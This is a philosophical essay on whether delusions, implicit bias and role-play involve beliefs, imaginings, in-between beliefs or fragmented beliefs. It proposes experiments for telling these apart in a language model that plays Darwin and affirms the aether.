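Kind objects that Egan's argument depends on treating functional roles too rigidly. She describes a new widow who knows that her husband is dead, but turns the alarm off quickly so as not to wake him, pours two glasses of wine and expects the next text message to be from him. Her belief that he is dead guides her behavior badly and fits poorly with her other beliefs, but nobody concludes that she is partly imagining his death. Kind's view is that she hasn't quite lost the belief that he is alive. Imaginings vary too. A child who imagines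 a monster in the closet can be terrified and insist on sleeping with the light on, even though her parents have just checked. If beliefs and imaginings can both vary this much, a delusion could be an unusual belief or an unusual imagining.

Egan can reasonably reply that the widow's belief came from overwhelming evidence, and that she would probably correct herself the moment she noticed the second glass. The Capgras patient's state, by contrast, differs from belief both in how it responds to evidence and in what it leads him to do, and pointing out the inconsistency doesn't correct it. Still, Kind's examples show that an uneven pattern is not enough by itself. Egan needs a pattern that neither a belief nor an imagining could produce, even under special conditions such as shock or fear.

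Bayne doubts that much depends on whether delusions count as beliefs. The philosopher Marga Reimer compares delusions to penguins, which are unusual birds but still birds, while her opponents might prefer to compare them to whales, which look like fish but aren't. Bayne suggests that the two sides agree on what patients do and disagree only about how far a state can differ from a typical belief and still be called a belief. Our ordinary concept of belief may not be precise enough to decide this.

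Bayne thinks the dispute has more substance if belief is a kind of commitment, subject to standards, but that bimagination is harder to defend on that view. An intermediate standard of consistency makes some sense. A person's beliefs should all be consistent with each other, while her imaginings need only be consistent within a single episode, so she can imagine a lake in Peru now and a cellar in Paris later. Bimaginings might have to be consistent across more situations than imaginings and fewer than beliefs. But a false belief is a failure in a way that a false daydream isn't, and he sees no coherent position between being answerable to truth and not being answerable to it.

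Egan could say that bimaginings *are* answerable to truth, since patients think they are describing how things are, and that bimaginings just often fail to meet that standard. This avoids the inconsistency, but a state that ought to be true and responds badly to evidence sounds very much like an irrational belief.

Bayne suspects that delusions vary. Some may involve real commitment, others may be closer to what he calls an "imaginative charade", and the same patient may shift from one occasion to another. He mentions a Capgras patient who took his parents for impostors when he saw them but readily recognized them on the telephone. The patient's responses, taken together, would form a mixed pattern even if he was in an ordinary state on each occasion.

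### Which parts go together

Noordhof calls bimagination "tailor-made" for delusions and regards this as its main weakness. Egan defines the state by how the deluded patient behaves, so the account fits the case perfectly but doesn't explain why the state mixes the roles of belief and imagining. Nor can we use it to predict when a bimagining will affect other beliefs or what feelings it will produce in a new patient. An account on which the patient has a belief and something interferes with it can do better, because we know roughly what beliefs do and how fear or distraction affects them.

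Sinhababu describes an explanation of Capgras delusion that does account for why the symptoms occur together. People who see a familiar face normally recognize whose it is and also have a feeling of familiarity, which shows up as a change in how well their skin conducts electricity. Either can occur without the other. People with prosopagnosia can't say whose face they are looking at. In one study, they correctly picked which of two faces they had seen before only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, yet they preferred the face they had seen before 70 per cent of the time. Capgras patients have the opposite impairment. They can identify the face but have neither the feeling nor the skin response, and the missing feeling leads them to believe that they are looking at an impostor.

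This explains why the delusion resists argument, since the feeling is missing again every time the patient looks at his wife. It would also explain why the patient in Bayne's example accepted his parents on the telephone. Sinhababu thinks it explains why the delusion leaves the patient's other beliefs mostly unchanged, too. He says that if he woke up and his skin looked blue, he would probably come to believe that it was blue and change few of his other beliefs. The comparison is not quite fair, because blue skin has few consequences and the disappearance of one's wife has many. A man who believed his wife had disappeared should still want to know where she went. Egan could therefore accept that the lost feeling causes the delusion and maintain that the delusion is a bimagining. He would still have to explain why a lost feeling produces this particular selection of parts.

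### What a bimagined aether would require

In the Darwin case, fluent answers and sound reasoning in Darwin's voice aren't evidence for bimagination, since a competent pretender can produce both. To count as bimagination, the state would have to do something that imagining for a pretense doesn't normally do, such as continue to guide answers after the user has ended the role-play.

The state would also need to differ from belief. It begins with an instruction rather than evidence about light, which is a plausible counterpart to imagining at will. More importantly, it should leave the model's modern physics in place. Suppose a user tells the model to stop being Darwin and asks whether light needs a medium, and the model says no. A few questions later, it concludes that a lamp couldn't light a wall across an empty gap. If this happened regularly, the state would still be supplying premises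 for reasoning after the pretense ended, as a belief does, but without adjusting the model's other beliefs. Alief, which needs a cue in the wording, predicts that the model would say the lamp could light the wall.

A halfway score on a truth probe wouldn't show Egan's mixed state, because that state combines different parts of the roles of belief and imagination, and a probe measures a single quantity. Asking the model whether it believes the claim or is imagining it wouldn't help much either, since such reports reveal little even about people.

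A model may also not have two distinct attitudes to mix. The blog post *bimagining, pimagining* (2016) argues that imagination is defined by its contrast with perceiving and believing, so that only a being capable of one is capable of the other. Before the contrast exists, "it's all a bit of a mush". If a model had no settled difference between treating something as true and treating it as true within a fiction, its muddled answers about the aether would not reflect a state between the two. Before calling that state bimagination, we would want to see the model reliably separate fact from fiction on other subjects.

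Whether the mixture would last depends on how the model acquired the character. If the character came from a prompt, any bimagining would end with the conversation. Until then, Darwin's earlier answers remain in the text the model is continuing. If the model kept making a claim about the aether, those answers might be the reason. An experimenter could check by deleting them and asking again.

Fine-tuning could make a mixture more durable. A person who noticed that she was reasoning from a claim she had just denied would be under some pressure to give up the claim or the denial. A model may correct itself in one conversation, but unless someone trains it further, the correction doesn't change the weights, and the same conflict can occur in the next. So Egan's reason for expecting bimagination to be rare, that it harms whoever has it, doesn't straightforwardly apply to models. More training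 could still remove the mixture, for instance by giving the model many examples in which Darwin accepts the aether and the assistant doesn't.

### Bimagining and a very absorbed performance

An absorbed performer can look like someone who bimagines, mostly because it is hard to ask a question that the performer won't take as part of the performance. Liao and Doggett note that if someone had asked Carrey "Who are you?" while he was immersed in the role, he might have heard it as "In the pretense, who are you?", to which "Andy Kaufman" is the right answer. Similarly, asking "Do you *really* believe in the aether?" invites another line of dialogue from a model whose prompt forbids it to mention that it is playing Darwin.

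The user therefore has to end the role explicitly and then set a task that matters outside the game, as the bowl of cat food does for the children. A request for help designing a real vacuum chamber would work if the design depends on whether light can cross it. A performer who has understood that the game is over should use modern physics throughout. If the model continues to answer in Darwin's voice, it is most likely still performing. The result would be interesting if the model relied on the aether while answering in the assistant's ordinary voice, but denied that the aether exists when asked directly.

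Even that result could come from a model that switches between two ordinary states, like the patient who accepted his parents on the telephone. Asking for the denial and the design in a single reply would make switching less likely but wouldn't rule it out. Repeating the test with a dozen other Victorian claims would be more informative. If the same parts of belief's role survived each time, an experimenter could predict how the model would treat the next claim, and bimagination would have some of the explanatory use that Noordhof finds lacking. If the surviving parts varied from claim to claim, calling the model's state a bimagining in each case would explain no more than a list of its answers.

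## In-between belief: having only part of what makes up a belief

Gendler and Egan both explain uneven behavior by adding a new kind of mental state. Schwitzgebel explains it with belief alone, holding that a person can have only part of what makes up a belief. He proposed this in a short paper in 2001 and worked it out in full in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002).

A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something under certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge has a cluster of dispositions. She will say so if a friend asks, go to the fridge if she wants a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house if that matters, and feel surprised if she opens the door and finds none. Schwitzgebel sorts these dispositions into behavioral, cognitive and phenomenal (relating to conscious experience). He calls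 the cluster that people associate with a belief its "dispositional stereotype", and on his account, believing something is just matching its stereotype well enough and in the right respects.

He compares beliefs to personality traits. Being hot-tempered is just having tendencies such as getting angry over small things and being slow to cool off. A belief is likewise a cluster of dispositions, no single one of which is necessary or sufficient for it. Someone with all of them has the belief and someone with none lacks it, but many people have only some.

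A missing reaction doesn't always count against a belief. Joe may keep quiet about his beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls these "excusing conditions" and doubts that anyone could write an exact rule for them. Roughly, a failure counts against the belief if we would expect other failures to come with it. Joe's stinginess affects only how he treats guests. If he denied having beer when he had no reason to hide it, we would expect other failures too, such as not looking in the fridge when he wanted a beer himself.

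### Ellen's Spanish and Juliet's students

Ellen, one of Schwitzgebel's examples, studied Spanish for four years in high school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses exceptions such as "anarquista", which is masculine when it refers to a man. She would take back her agreement if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish nouns, but saying so would be misleading if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation.

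His best-known case is Juliet, the white philosophy professor whose bias Albahari explains by contradictory beliefs. Juliet has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, and she argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks around on the first day of class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised by a good essay when a black student wrote it, and her bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

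Schwitzgebel says that a simple "yes, she believes it" is fine if we want to know what Juliet will argue in a debate, and a simple "no" is fair if one black student is advising another about whether to take her class. He compares her with his computer, which is stable except when it has recently run a print job. It is stable enough for his son to play games on during a flight, but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation. To describe the computer accurately, we have to say when it crashes. Likewise, an accurate report about Juliet lists how she argues, grades and reacts. Once we know all her dispositions, "the case is closed", and asking what she *really* believes adds nothing.

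Gendler would say that Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Schwitzgebel objects that this draws too sharp a line between thoughtful and automatic responses, since considered opinions often resist evidence and habits respond to it. For example, a person who starts parking in a new lot soon turns the right way when leaving the office. He does agree with Gendler that the man trembling on the glass floor still believes it will hold, because the man's behavior departs from that belief only narrowly, whereas Juliet's bias extends to her inferences and her judgments of particular people.

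He also rejects the view that Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't. That would be like calling the computer both reliable and unreliable, which makes sense only if someone adds when it is reliable and when it isn't. His reasons are partly practical, since people could too easily think themselves free of prejudice if sincerely endorsing equality were enough for believing in it. He applies the same standard to himself. He says he values family over work, but he leaves early for the office and comes home late, and when he asks whether he really believes what he says, he answers "kind of".

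### Sixty percent sure, or sure in six settings out of ten

Ellen is quite confident of the rule in some situations and would be quite confident that it is false in others. Schwitzgebel thinks that replacing "kind of" with a percentage would misdescribe her, because she isn't 60 percent confident of anything about Spanish nouns.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that Ada and Tom have each heard that a bridge is closed. Across ten ordinary settings, such as reading email, planning errands and driving to work, Ada is always 60 percent sure that the bridge is closed. In six of those settings Tom is certain that it is closed, and in the other four he is certain that it is open. Their average confidence is the same, since Tom's is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.6.

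Suppose Ada and Tom are each offered a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge is closed, and they care only about their expected winnings. The ticket is always worth 60 cents to Ada. To Tom, it is worth $1 in six settings and nothing in the other four.

| Price of the ticket | Settings in which Ada buys | Settings in which Tom buys |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 80 cents | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

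Ada's choice depends on the price and Tom's depends on the setting, but we can't tell from the 60 percent figure which of them we are dealing with.

The same problem arises with a language model, whose answers can vary because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose an experimenter asks the Darwin character about light in ten wordings, ten times each, and the answer is the aether 60 times out of 100. The character might have given that answer about six times for each wording. Or it might have given it every time for six wordings and never for the other four, which would be much closer to Ellen and Tom. The overall score is 60 percent in both cases. Even the first result wouldn't show that the character is 60 percent confident, since a speaker with that much confidence might say "probably" every time.

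Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies that degrees of belief can handle these cases after all. A person's degree of belief in a claim depends on what else she has to go on. If *D* stands for the degree, *p* for the claim, and *B* and *B*₁ for two bodies of background information, then the same person can consistently have

*D*(*p*, *B*) = 0 and *D*(*p*, *B*₁) = 1.

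Tom would fit this if driving brought different information to mind than reading email does. A degree of belief might also change with mood. Antonio, one of the examples from 2001, in some situations feels sure that God exists and in others feels equally sure that he doesn't. Rowbottom warns that strong feelings are a poor guide to strong beliefs, because people feel little about what they take for granted. But if Antonio's bets changed with his feelings, that would suggest his degree of belief is unstable. In-between believing might then simply be a degree of belief that is "highly sensitive to changes in context".

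Schwitzgebel has two objections to the idea that Juliet's degree of belief shifts. When she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, she still has some attitude to racial equality, and he thinks shifting degrees can't explain what it is. Her reactions can also conflict at a single moment, as when she undervalues a black student's essay on intellectual equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

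In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom answers both. On the lawn, Juliet can have a definite degree of belief that changes only when something specific happens, such as meeting a black student. In the essay case, she may be wrong about her own degree of belief, or it may be fluctuating too quickly for anyone to notice. He claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in some of these cases, and he admits that the rival accounts are hard to tell apart by observation.

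Rowbottom's answer about the lawn is convincing. But describing Tom this way takes a separate number for each setting instead of a single percentage, and the result looks a lot like Schwitzgebel's list written in numbers. The essay case is harder for Rowbottom to explain, because Juliet's judgment doesn't match her grading even within one setting.

Language models allow an unusual test of this. An experimenter can copy a conversation at any point and ask each copy a different question, so the model has no time to change between questions. One copy might deny that light needs a medium while the other reasons as if it did. Rowbottom could still say that each question changes the context. That may be right, but any two questions differ in some way, so he could explain every possible result like this.

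### Causes underneath the pattern

Many philosophers of mind are representationalists, who hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays a certain role in the mind. They object to defining belief by dispositions, because dispositions need an underlying cause. If a glass breaks when someone taps it, its structure and the force of the tap explain why, and calling it fragile adds little. The same applies to inference. Someone who believes that all tigers are striped, and then learns that the animal in front of her is a tiger, comes to believe that it is striped. Something in her produced the new belief, and we can't identify it just by listing what she tends to conclude.

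Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that the in-between cases are a "mixed bag" of problems with different causes. They draw on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between failing to store a belief and failing to access it. Another of the 2001 examples concerns a college acquaintance named Konstantin, whose name becomes harder to recall over the decades. A person who can still pick the name out of a list must have it stored but has trouble accessing it. Antonio has conflicting beliefs that guide him in different places, making him a theist in church and an agnostic or atheist in the seminar room. For Juliet, Moore and Botterill suggest that her biased reactions come from information in a part of her mind that she can't consciously access.

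These differences affect what would change the pattern. A hint helps Konstantin recall the name, but it would do little for Juliet, who may already know about her bias. Similarly, a model may fail to use a fact about light because it never learned the fact in training, or because the wording of the question doesn't bring it out. The model could give the same wrong answers in either case until someone tried a hint.

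Moore and Botterill also doubt that most beliefs have a matching stereotype. They argue that, as with Gene's missing umbrella, what a belief leads someone to do depends on the rest of his mind. Believing that it is 6:30 in the morning might lead one person to go back to sleep and another to jump out of bed to catch a train. Believing that Napoleon died on St. Helena leads to hardly anything, except perhaps saying so when someone asks. On their view, the belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have a stereotype only because people tend to want similar things from beer and fridges.

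Schwitzgebel had considered part of this criticism before it appeared. His account of belief can mention other mental states, so a stereotype can include "goes to the fridge *if she wants a beer*". Moore and Botterill think that filling in all these conditions would produce an endless list. Schwitzgebel accepts that nobody could complete it, but points out that nobody could list everything a smart person tends to do either. This seems a fair reply for the belief about beer, but less so for the one about Napoleon, because there is little to put on its list.

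Schwitzgebel offers his account as a supplement to representational theories and thinks that a mismatch should prompt research into its causes. He denies only that finding the cause would settle what the person really believes. He adds that having a representation isn't enough for belief, since the early stages of vision contain representations that nobody believes. A representation also has to be integrated with the rest of the mind, and it can be partially integrated. Moore and Botterill come close to agreeing, because they too accept that there may be no clear answer about what Juliet, as a person, believes. Their criticism weakens in-between belief more as an explanation than as a description.

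### Belief without feelings

Two of the three kinds of disposition apply fairly easily to a language model, since it can assert things and draw conclusions. Nobody knows whether it can have the third kind, which includes feeling surprise.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two versions of the dispositional theory. Narrow dispositionalism requires only dispositions to act and to enter other mental states. Wide dispositionalism also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel's theory is wide, so a system without experiences could match only part of a belief's stereotype. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on his view, such a system could be a borderline believer at most.

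This makes the wide version awkward for studying models. If models feel nothing, then a model has only an in-between belief that Paris is the capital of France, however consistently it says so and reasons from it. Its attitude to the aether would be in-between for the same reason, so the wide version would lose the narrow version's distinction between stable and unstable claims.

Schwitzgebel counts experience as part of what makes up a belief, partly to account for beings whose beliefs never show in their behavior. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. If they count as believers, it must be because of what goes on inside them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that cognitive dispositions can account for such cases too, and they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that adding experience explains more. They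 think we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether the aliens were conscious.

Their examples are language agents, programs that combine a language model with written records of the agent's observations and goals. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Such an agent gives a narrow dispositionalist many actions to use as evidence of belief, whereas an ordinary chatbot mostly has goals that a user supplies.

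Schwitzgebel himself has suggested a consciousness-neutral notion for language models, which he writes as "belief*", with an asterisk. A model believes* a claim if it meets roughly four conditions:

- It consistently asserts the claim when asked directly.
- It often asserts the claim when other things it is writing make it relevant.
- It rarely denies the claim or says that it doesn't know.
- When the claim and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to the conversation, it commonly says that too and comes to believe* it.

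He tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model. He thought it didn't believe* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, but that it might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France. It contradicted him when he suggested that the capital was Nice, and it relied on the fact when recommending places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He expects that people will soon just say "believe", without the asterisk.

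### Darwin's profile

We can use belief* to turn the question about Darwin's aether into a set of things to count. The results below are invented and assume ten trials of each kind. The assistant's column shows the results after the user has ended the role-play.

| Disposition of someone who believes in the aether | As Darwin | As the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Says that light needs the aether, when asked directly | 10 | 0 |
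| Says so when the user rewords the question | 7 | 0 |
| Still says so after "Are you sure?" | 5 | 0 |
| Brings up the aether where it is relevant | 6 | 1 |
| Concludes that a lamp couldn't light a wall across an empty gap | 4 | 2 |
| Feels surprise on learning that light needs no medium | Unknown | Unknown |

On Schwitzgebel's account, the right way to report what the model believes is more or less to give the table itself. As Darwin, the model reliably asserts that the aether exists but reasons from it less than half the time. As the assistant, it denies that the aether exists but occasionally reasons from it. Averaging the columns would hide these differences.

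Excusing conditions complicate how we read the table. A person who has decided to lie about her beer can still fully believe that it is there, and the same should hold for someone playing a part. If the model says that light needs the aether because a prompt told it to play Darwin, this doesn't count against its believing*, outside the part, that light needs no medium. In the assistant's column, the two wrong answers about the lamp and the stray mention of the aether have no such excuse, so they are the best evidence in the table that the modern view doesn't fully guide the assistant.

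In Darwin's column, the failures count against the *character's* belief in the aether, unless something excuses them. The model may be bad at reasoning about gaps and media, which Schwitzgebel would treat as a partial excuse at best. We could check this with a question about sound. If the model, as Darwin, regularly concludes that nobody could hear a bell ringing in an airless jar, it can reason from "this needs a medium" to "this can't cross an empty space". Its six failures with the lamp would then be evidence about the character's belief in the aether in particular.

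If we read the columns separately, we treat Darwin and the assistant as two believers. Someone who thinks there is only the network would have to combine the columns into one very uneven profile. The dispositional account can describe either reading, but it doesn't determine which is right.

### Whether the list explains anything

Calling the model's state in-between doesn't explain why the model got the lamp wrong, because the label adds nothing to what the table already shows. But Schwitzgebel also describes common ways in which people deviate from a stereotype, and some of these let us make predictions.

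Ellen's case is an example of "unreflective inconsistency", in which a person fails to connect things they already know. She should stop endorsing the rule once someone mentions "anarquista". If the assistant's mistakes about the lamp were similar, reminding it that starlight crosses nearly empty space should correct them. In "peripheral ignorance", a person lacks some related piece of knowledge. Joe might know that his fridge is full of Budweiser but not that Budweiser is beer. A model could similarly fail to connect "the luminiferous medium" with the aether, and telling it that they are the same should fix the problem. If the cause were alief, telling it this should not help much. An experimenter could therefore tell these explanations apart, but would have to rely on the specific pattern rather than the label "in-between".

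The label also covers a great deal, and Rowbottom complains that it threatens to cover everything, since there are always circumstances, such as being very drunk, in which a person couldn't produce even a name she knows perfectly well. Schwitzgebel can excuse the drunk, as he excuses Joe when Joe has blacked out. But without an exact rule about excuses, two people could look at the same table and disagree about whether the model believes* the claim fully or only in part. The label also fits Egan's delusional patients and nearly any model that is less than perfectly consistent. No pattern of answers could show that the account is false, since someone applying it can list whatever answers the model gives.

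An experiment could undermine the usefulness of talking about belief in models at all. Schwitzgebel says that belief stereotypes would have little point if cases like Ellen's were the norm. Ascribing beliefs is useful because people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have the others. Whether this holds for a language model is an open question that someone could test with, say, 100 claims. Suppose the model asserts 50 of them when asked directly and denies the rest. If it reasons from 40 of the claims it asserts and only 5 of those it denies, its assertions are a good guide to its reasoning, and a mixed case like the aether is an exception. If it reasons from 20 in each group, its assertions don't help predict its reasoning, and calling them beliefs would be misleading.

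## The view that belief and pretense are enough

Egan, who proposed bimagination, has also defended a more conservative explanation of uneven behavior, in which people have ordinary beliefs but don't use all of them all the time. If he is right, many cases that seem to call for a new category may involve beliefs that don't come to mind when needed. Pretense and assumptions adopted for particular tasks could explain many of the remaining cases. An assumption is strictly neither a belief nor a pretense, but we can show that people make assumptions without appealing to cases like delusions or glass floors.

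### Beliefs in compartments

The philosopher David Lewis once held three inconsistent beliefs about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railroad tracks ran roughly north–south, and that the street and the tracks were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. Asked which way is north, they point across the street when they are on Nassau Street and along the tracks when they are on the train. They never act as if Princeton had an impossible geography, and it is hard to say what acting that way would involve.

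Egan concludes that such a person has two consistent sets of beliefs and uses one at a time, rather than having a single inconsistent set. Lewis wrote that a fragmented body of beliefs "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Philosophers often compare belief to a map by which we steer. Egan, following Seth Yalcin, compares a fragmented believer to someone with an atlas, who consults different pages in different situations. In an earlier paper, *Seeing and believing* (2008), he holds that all actual people have fragmented beliefs.

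Rewording a question can be enough to change whether someone can use a piece of information to answer it. Lucille, one of Egan's examples, hesitates when someone asks her the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, and then says she doesn't know. But when asked whether the child's name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Both answers depend on the same piece of information, so no single level of confidence in it explains both.

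Another example comes from a friend of Egan's, who was watching a movie when a storm cut off the power to the house, and decided to go upstairs and check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity but didn't use this knowledge when deciding. Alief wouldn't explain this well, because alief is an automatic response and going upstairs was a deliberate act with a purpose.

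A full description of a fragmented believer has to include when she uses each set of beliefs. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo do this with an "access table", which pairs each way of eliciting information from a person with the information she then has available. Lucille's table would have one row for the open question and another for the question that mentions Gretl. A row may also have to specify the kind of behavior. Egan describes a chess player, Ron, who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. Ron seems to be using two sets of beliefs at the same time, one for his moves and another for his advice.

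*The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum 2021) collects experimental evidence for this picture. In one experiment, participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth, there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, but the experimenters retracted this in the next message. After a ten-minute distraction, 90 percent of the participants who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or the gas when they answered questions about the fire. One attributed the toxic fumes to "burning paint". Yet over 90 percent could recall the correction when asked.

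Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that participants stored the original story in one compartment and the correction in another, and that questions about causes activated the first. The experiment is not conclusive, because participants had no other explanation for the fire and some may have offered the only one they had heard. A result from conditioning research is harder to explain that way. If a dog learns in one place to expect food when a bell rings and unlearns this in another, it will salivate at the bell again when it returns to the first. Similar relapses occur in people, and in one study a learned response returned even after 160 trials of unlearning. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the unlearning affected only the compartment that was active at the time.

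They also offer a tentative theory of what opens a compartment. Each compartment has a heading, usually the setting where the person learned its contents. Someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café should recall it more easily when something reminds her of the café. Contradictory beliefs within one compartment lead the person to revise one of them, but contradictions between compartments can persist unnoticed.

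### Compartments in a language model

A network that has learned to continue both Victorian letters and modern physics textbooks could plausibly draw on different information depending on which of them a question resembles. The Darwin prompt would then lead it to draw on Victorian information, which includes the existence of an aether. If the user rewords the question in modern terms, the network could draw on modern physics instead and give a modern answer, even though the user never ended the role-play.

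The answer also depends on wording if the model has an alief, but a compartment contains beliefs the model can reason from. If a user describes the lamp and the empty gap in Victorian language, without mentioning the aether, a model with a Victorian compartment should conclude that the lamp couldn't light the wall. A model with only an alief should give an ordinary modern answer.

The account must limit how many compartments it allows. Suppose an experimenter asks the Darwin character ten yes-or-no questions about the aether, five in Victorian language and five in modern language. The answers could form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. If the model has one compartment for each style, and each compartment always gives the same answer about the aether, only 2 × 2 = 4 of those patterns can occur, and almost any other result would count against the hypothesis. If we allow a separate compartment for every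 question, all 1,024 patterns fit. Egan raises this worry himself, and thinks it should be possible for a subject to behave in a way that it would be wrong to explain by beliefs at all.

If belief can be fragmented without limit, fragmented belief and in-between belief make the same predictions. On both accounts, the model can assert that the aether exists under some wordings but not others, maintain the claim against some challenges, and use it in some tasks. Both describe this behavior by listing conditions and responses, and Egan leaves open how different the two approaches ultimately are.

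If it is given a limit, fragmented belief also predicts that answers will change in groups. A question that elicits belief in the aether should also elicit other parts of a Victorian outlook, such as ignorance of DNA, because they belong to the same compartment. In-between belief is compatible with such grouping but gives no reason to expect it. If Darwin's belief in the aether came and went independently of his other beliefs, that would be evidence against a Victorian compartment, though Schwitzgebel's account could still describe the result.

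A more basic problem is that the model was told to speak as Darwin, whereas nobody asked Lewis to believe that the tracks ran north–south. Compartments are a more natural explanation when researchers fine-tune false facts into a model without any mention of pretending. Such a model resembles Lewis quite closely if it gives the false recipe for Roman concrete in one answer and the real one in another.

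### Premises for a particular task

A party organizer who expects 60 of her 100 guests to come may still order 100 chairs, because running out would be embarrassing. She takes it as given that everyone will come when she orders chairs, but would go by her real expectation if she were betting on the attendance. Philosophers call taking a claim as given in this way "acceptance". L. Jonathan Cohen used the term for a policy of treating a claim as a premise, whether or not one feels it to be true. Michael Bratman, whom Van Leeuwen quotes, describes belief as the "default cognitive background" for planning, and acceptance as an adjustment to that background in a specific practical context.

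Unlike a fragment, an accepted premise is under the person's control. The organizer can adopt it for good practical reasons and drop it when she has finished with the chairs. She also knows she is doing this, so if someone asks whether everyone will really come, she can say she is only planning as if they will.

This view describes many ordinary exchanges with a language model well. A user might ask the model to suppose that light needs an aether and work out what would happen to a lamp's light at an empty gap. A competent model uses the premise throughout, even if the user rewords the question, and does not need to sound convinced of it. If the user asks "Are you sure?", the model should point out that it was only asked to suppose the premise.

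Acceptance fits Darwin less well, because he presents the aether as true. The model could be accepting the premise "I am Darwin in 1882" and answering accordingly, never admitting to an assumption because it was instructed not to mention the role. But acceptance that includes a part to play and a rule against stepping out of it is very similar to pretense.

### A separate store for make-believe

Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, explain how pretending could produce fluent and intelligent behavior without any change in belief. They propose that the mind keeps imagined claims in a store separate from its beliefs, which they call the Possible World Box. When a child pretends that a banana is a telephone, the premise "this is a telephone" goes into this box. The child's ordinary beliefs go in too, apart from those that conflict with the premise. She can then infer that she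 should hold one end near her ear and the other near her mouth.

Nichols and Stich propose that the same mechanism carries out inferences in both stores. They also propose that people filter out conflicting beliefs during pretense with the mechanism they use every day to revise beliefs after learning something new. In one of their examples, a father who thinks his baby is asleep hears a teddy bear hit the floor, followed by giggling, and immediately revises several beliefs. In pretense, the premise takes the place of the new information.

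Nichols and Stich tested their theory against episodes of pretense from adults and children. In a pretend fast food restaurant, a student playing the cashier charged $4.85, took $20 in play money and handed back $15.15. The student used real arithmetic inside the fiction, as the theory predicts. People also invent details that don't follow from anything, so Nichols and Stich added a mechanism for embellishment. In another scenario, for example, a diner said she was allergic to pepper and later explained that she had made this up.

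Pretenders also need a reason to do these things. Nichols and Stich think that a person pretending to be a train makes jerky movements and says "chugga chugga" because she wants to behave in a way that fits the description in the box. This is an ordinary desire, and she acts on it using ordinary beliefs about what trains do.

On this theory, a model playing Darwin has to keep its arithmetic and knowledge of English while filtering out everything that Darwin wouldn't accept. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows how people decide which beliefs to revise. If the model stops affirming the aether when a user rewords the question, the filter may have missed the modern view. An amateur actor who had read one book about Victorian science would make similar mistakes, and we wouldn't conclude that his attitude to the aether was partly belief.

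Slips of this kind should only go toward what the model would say outside the character. Filtering explains why modern physics might appear in the model's portrayal of Darwin, but not why Darwin's physics would appear in the assistant's answers after the role-play has ended. To explain that, a defender of pretense needs to suppose that quarantine has failed.

### How quarantine fails

People usually keep pretense separate from belief. Nichols and Stich asked their adult subjects whether it had ever seemed to them that they were really in a restaurant, and all said no. The ability appears early. In an experiment they describe, three- and four-year-olds almost always remembered correctly what they had pretended, though most of the three-year-olds couldn't report their own earlier false beliefs.

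Feelings cross the boundary fairly easily. When a four-year-old girl suggested to a boy her age that they pretend a monster was coming, he refused because it was "too scary". Gendler calls this contagion. Van Leeuwen accepts that it happens but points out that a boundary can be permeable and still exist. If there were no boundary, people would lose track of what is real whenever they read a novel.

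Merely considering a claim can affect what people believe as well as what they feel. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a study in which participants thought through how firefighting might be connected with attitudes to risk. They came to believe in the connection they had thought up, and kept relying on it in concrete cases after the experimenters had shown them data against it. In other experiments, people drew inferences from information they had already been told was false.

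An ordinary leak could therefore explain why an assistant mentions the aether shortly after playing Darwin. This explanation is simpler than bimagination as long as the leaks are occasional and a reminder stops them. If the assistant regularly used claims about the aether as premises and reminders made no difference, it would be misleading to call those claims quarantined. A defender of pretense has to decide in advance how much leaking the account allows, or the account will be very hard to refute.

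### Van Leeuwen's tests for factual belief

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, offers three tests that could help identify the background beliefs behind a performance. The most important is that a factual belief guides behavior in every practical setting where its content is relevant. His beliefs about Napoleon don't affect how he orders pizza, but they would if the shop offered a discount for Napoleon trivia. They would also guide him if he were pretending to be Napoleon. Imagining that he *is* Napoleon guides him only during the game, and he wouldn't use it to try to claim the discount.

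Factual beliefs continue to operate during pretense. Van Leeuwen cites an experiment in which adults on a pretend picnic with children took a real bite out of a Playdough "cookie". The children were surprised, which they wouldn't have been if they had forgotten it was Playdough. An actor likewise has to remember where the trap door is to drop through it at the right moment.

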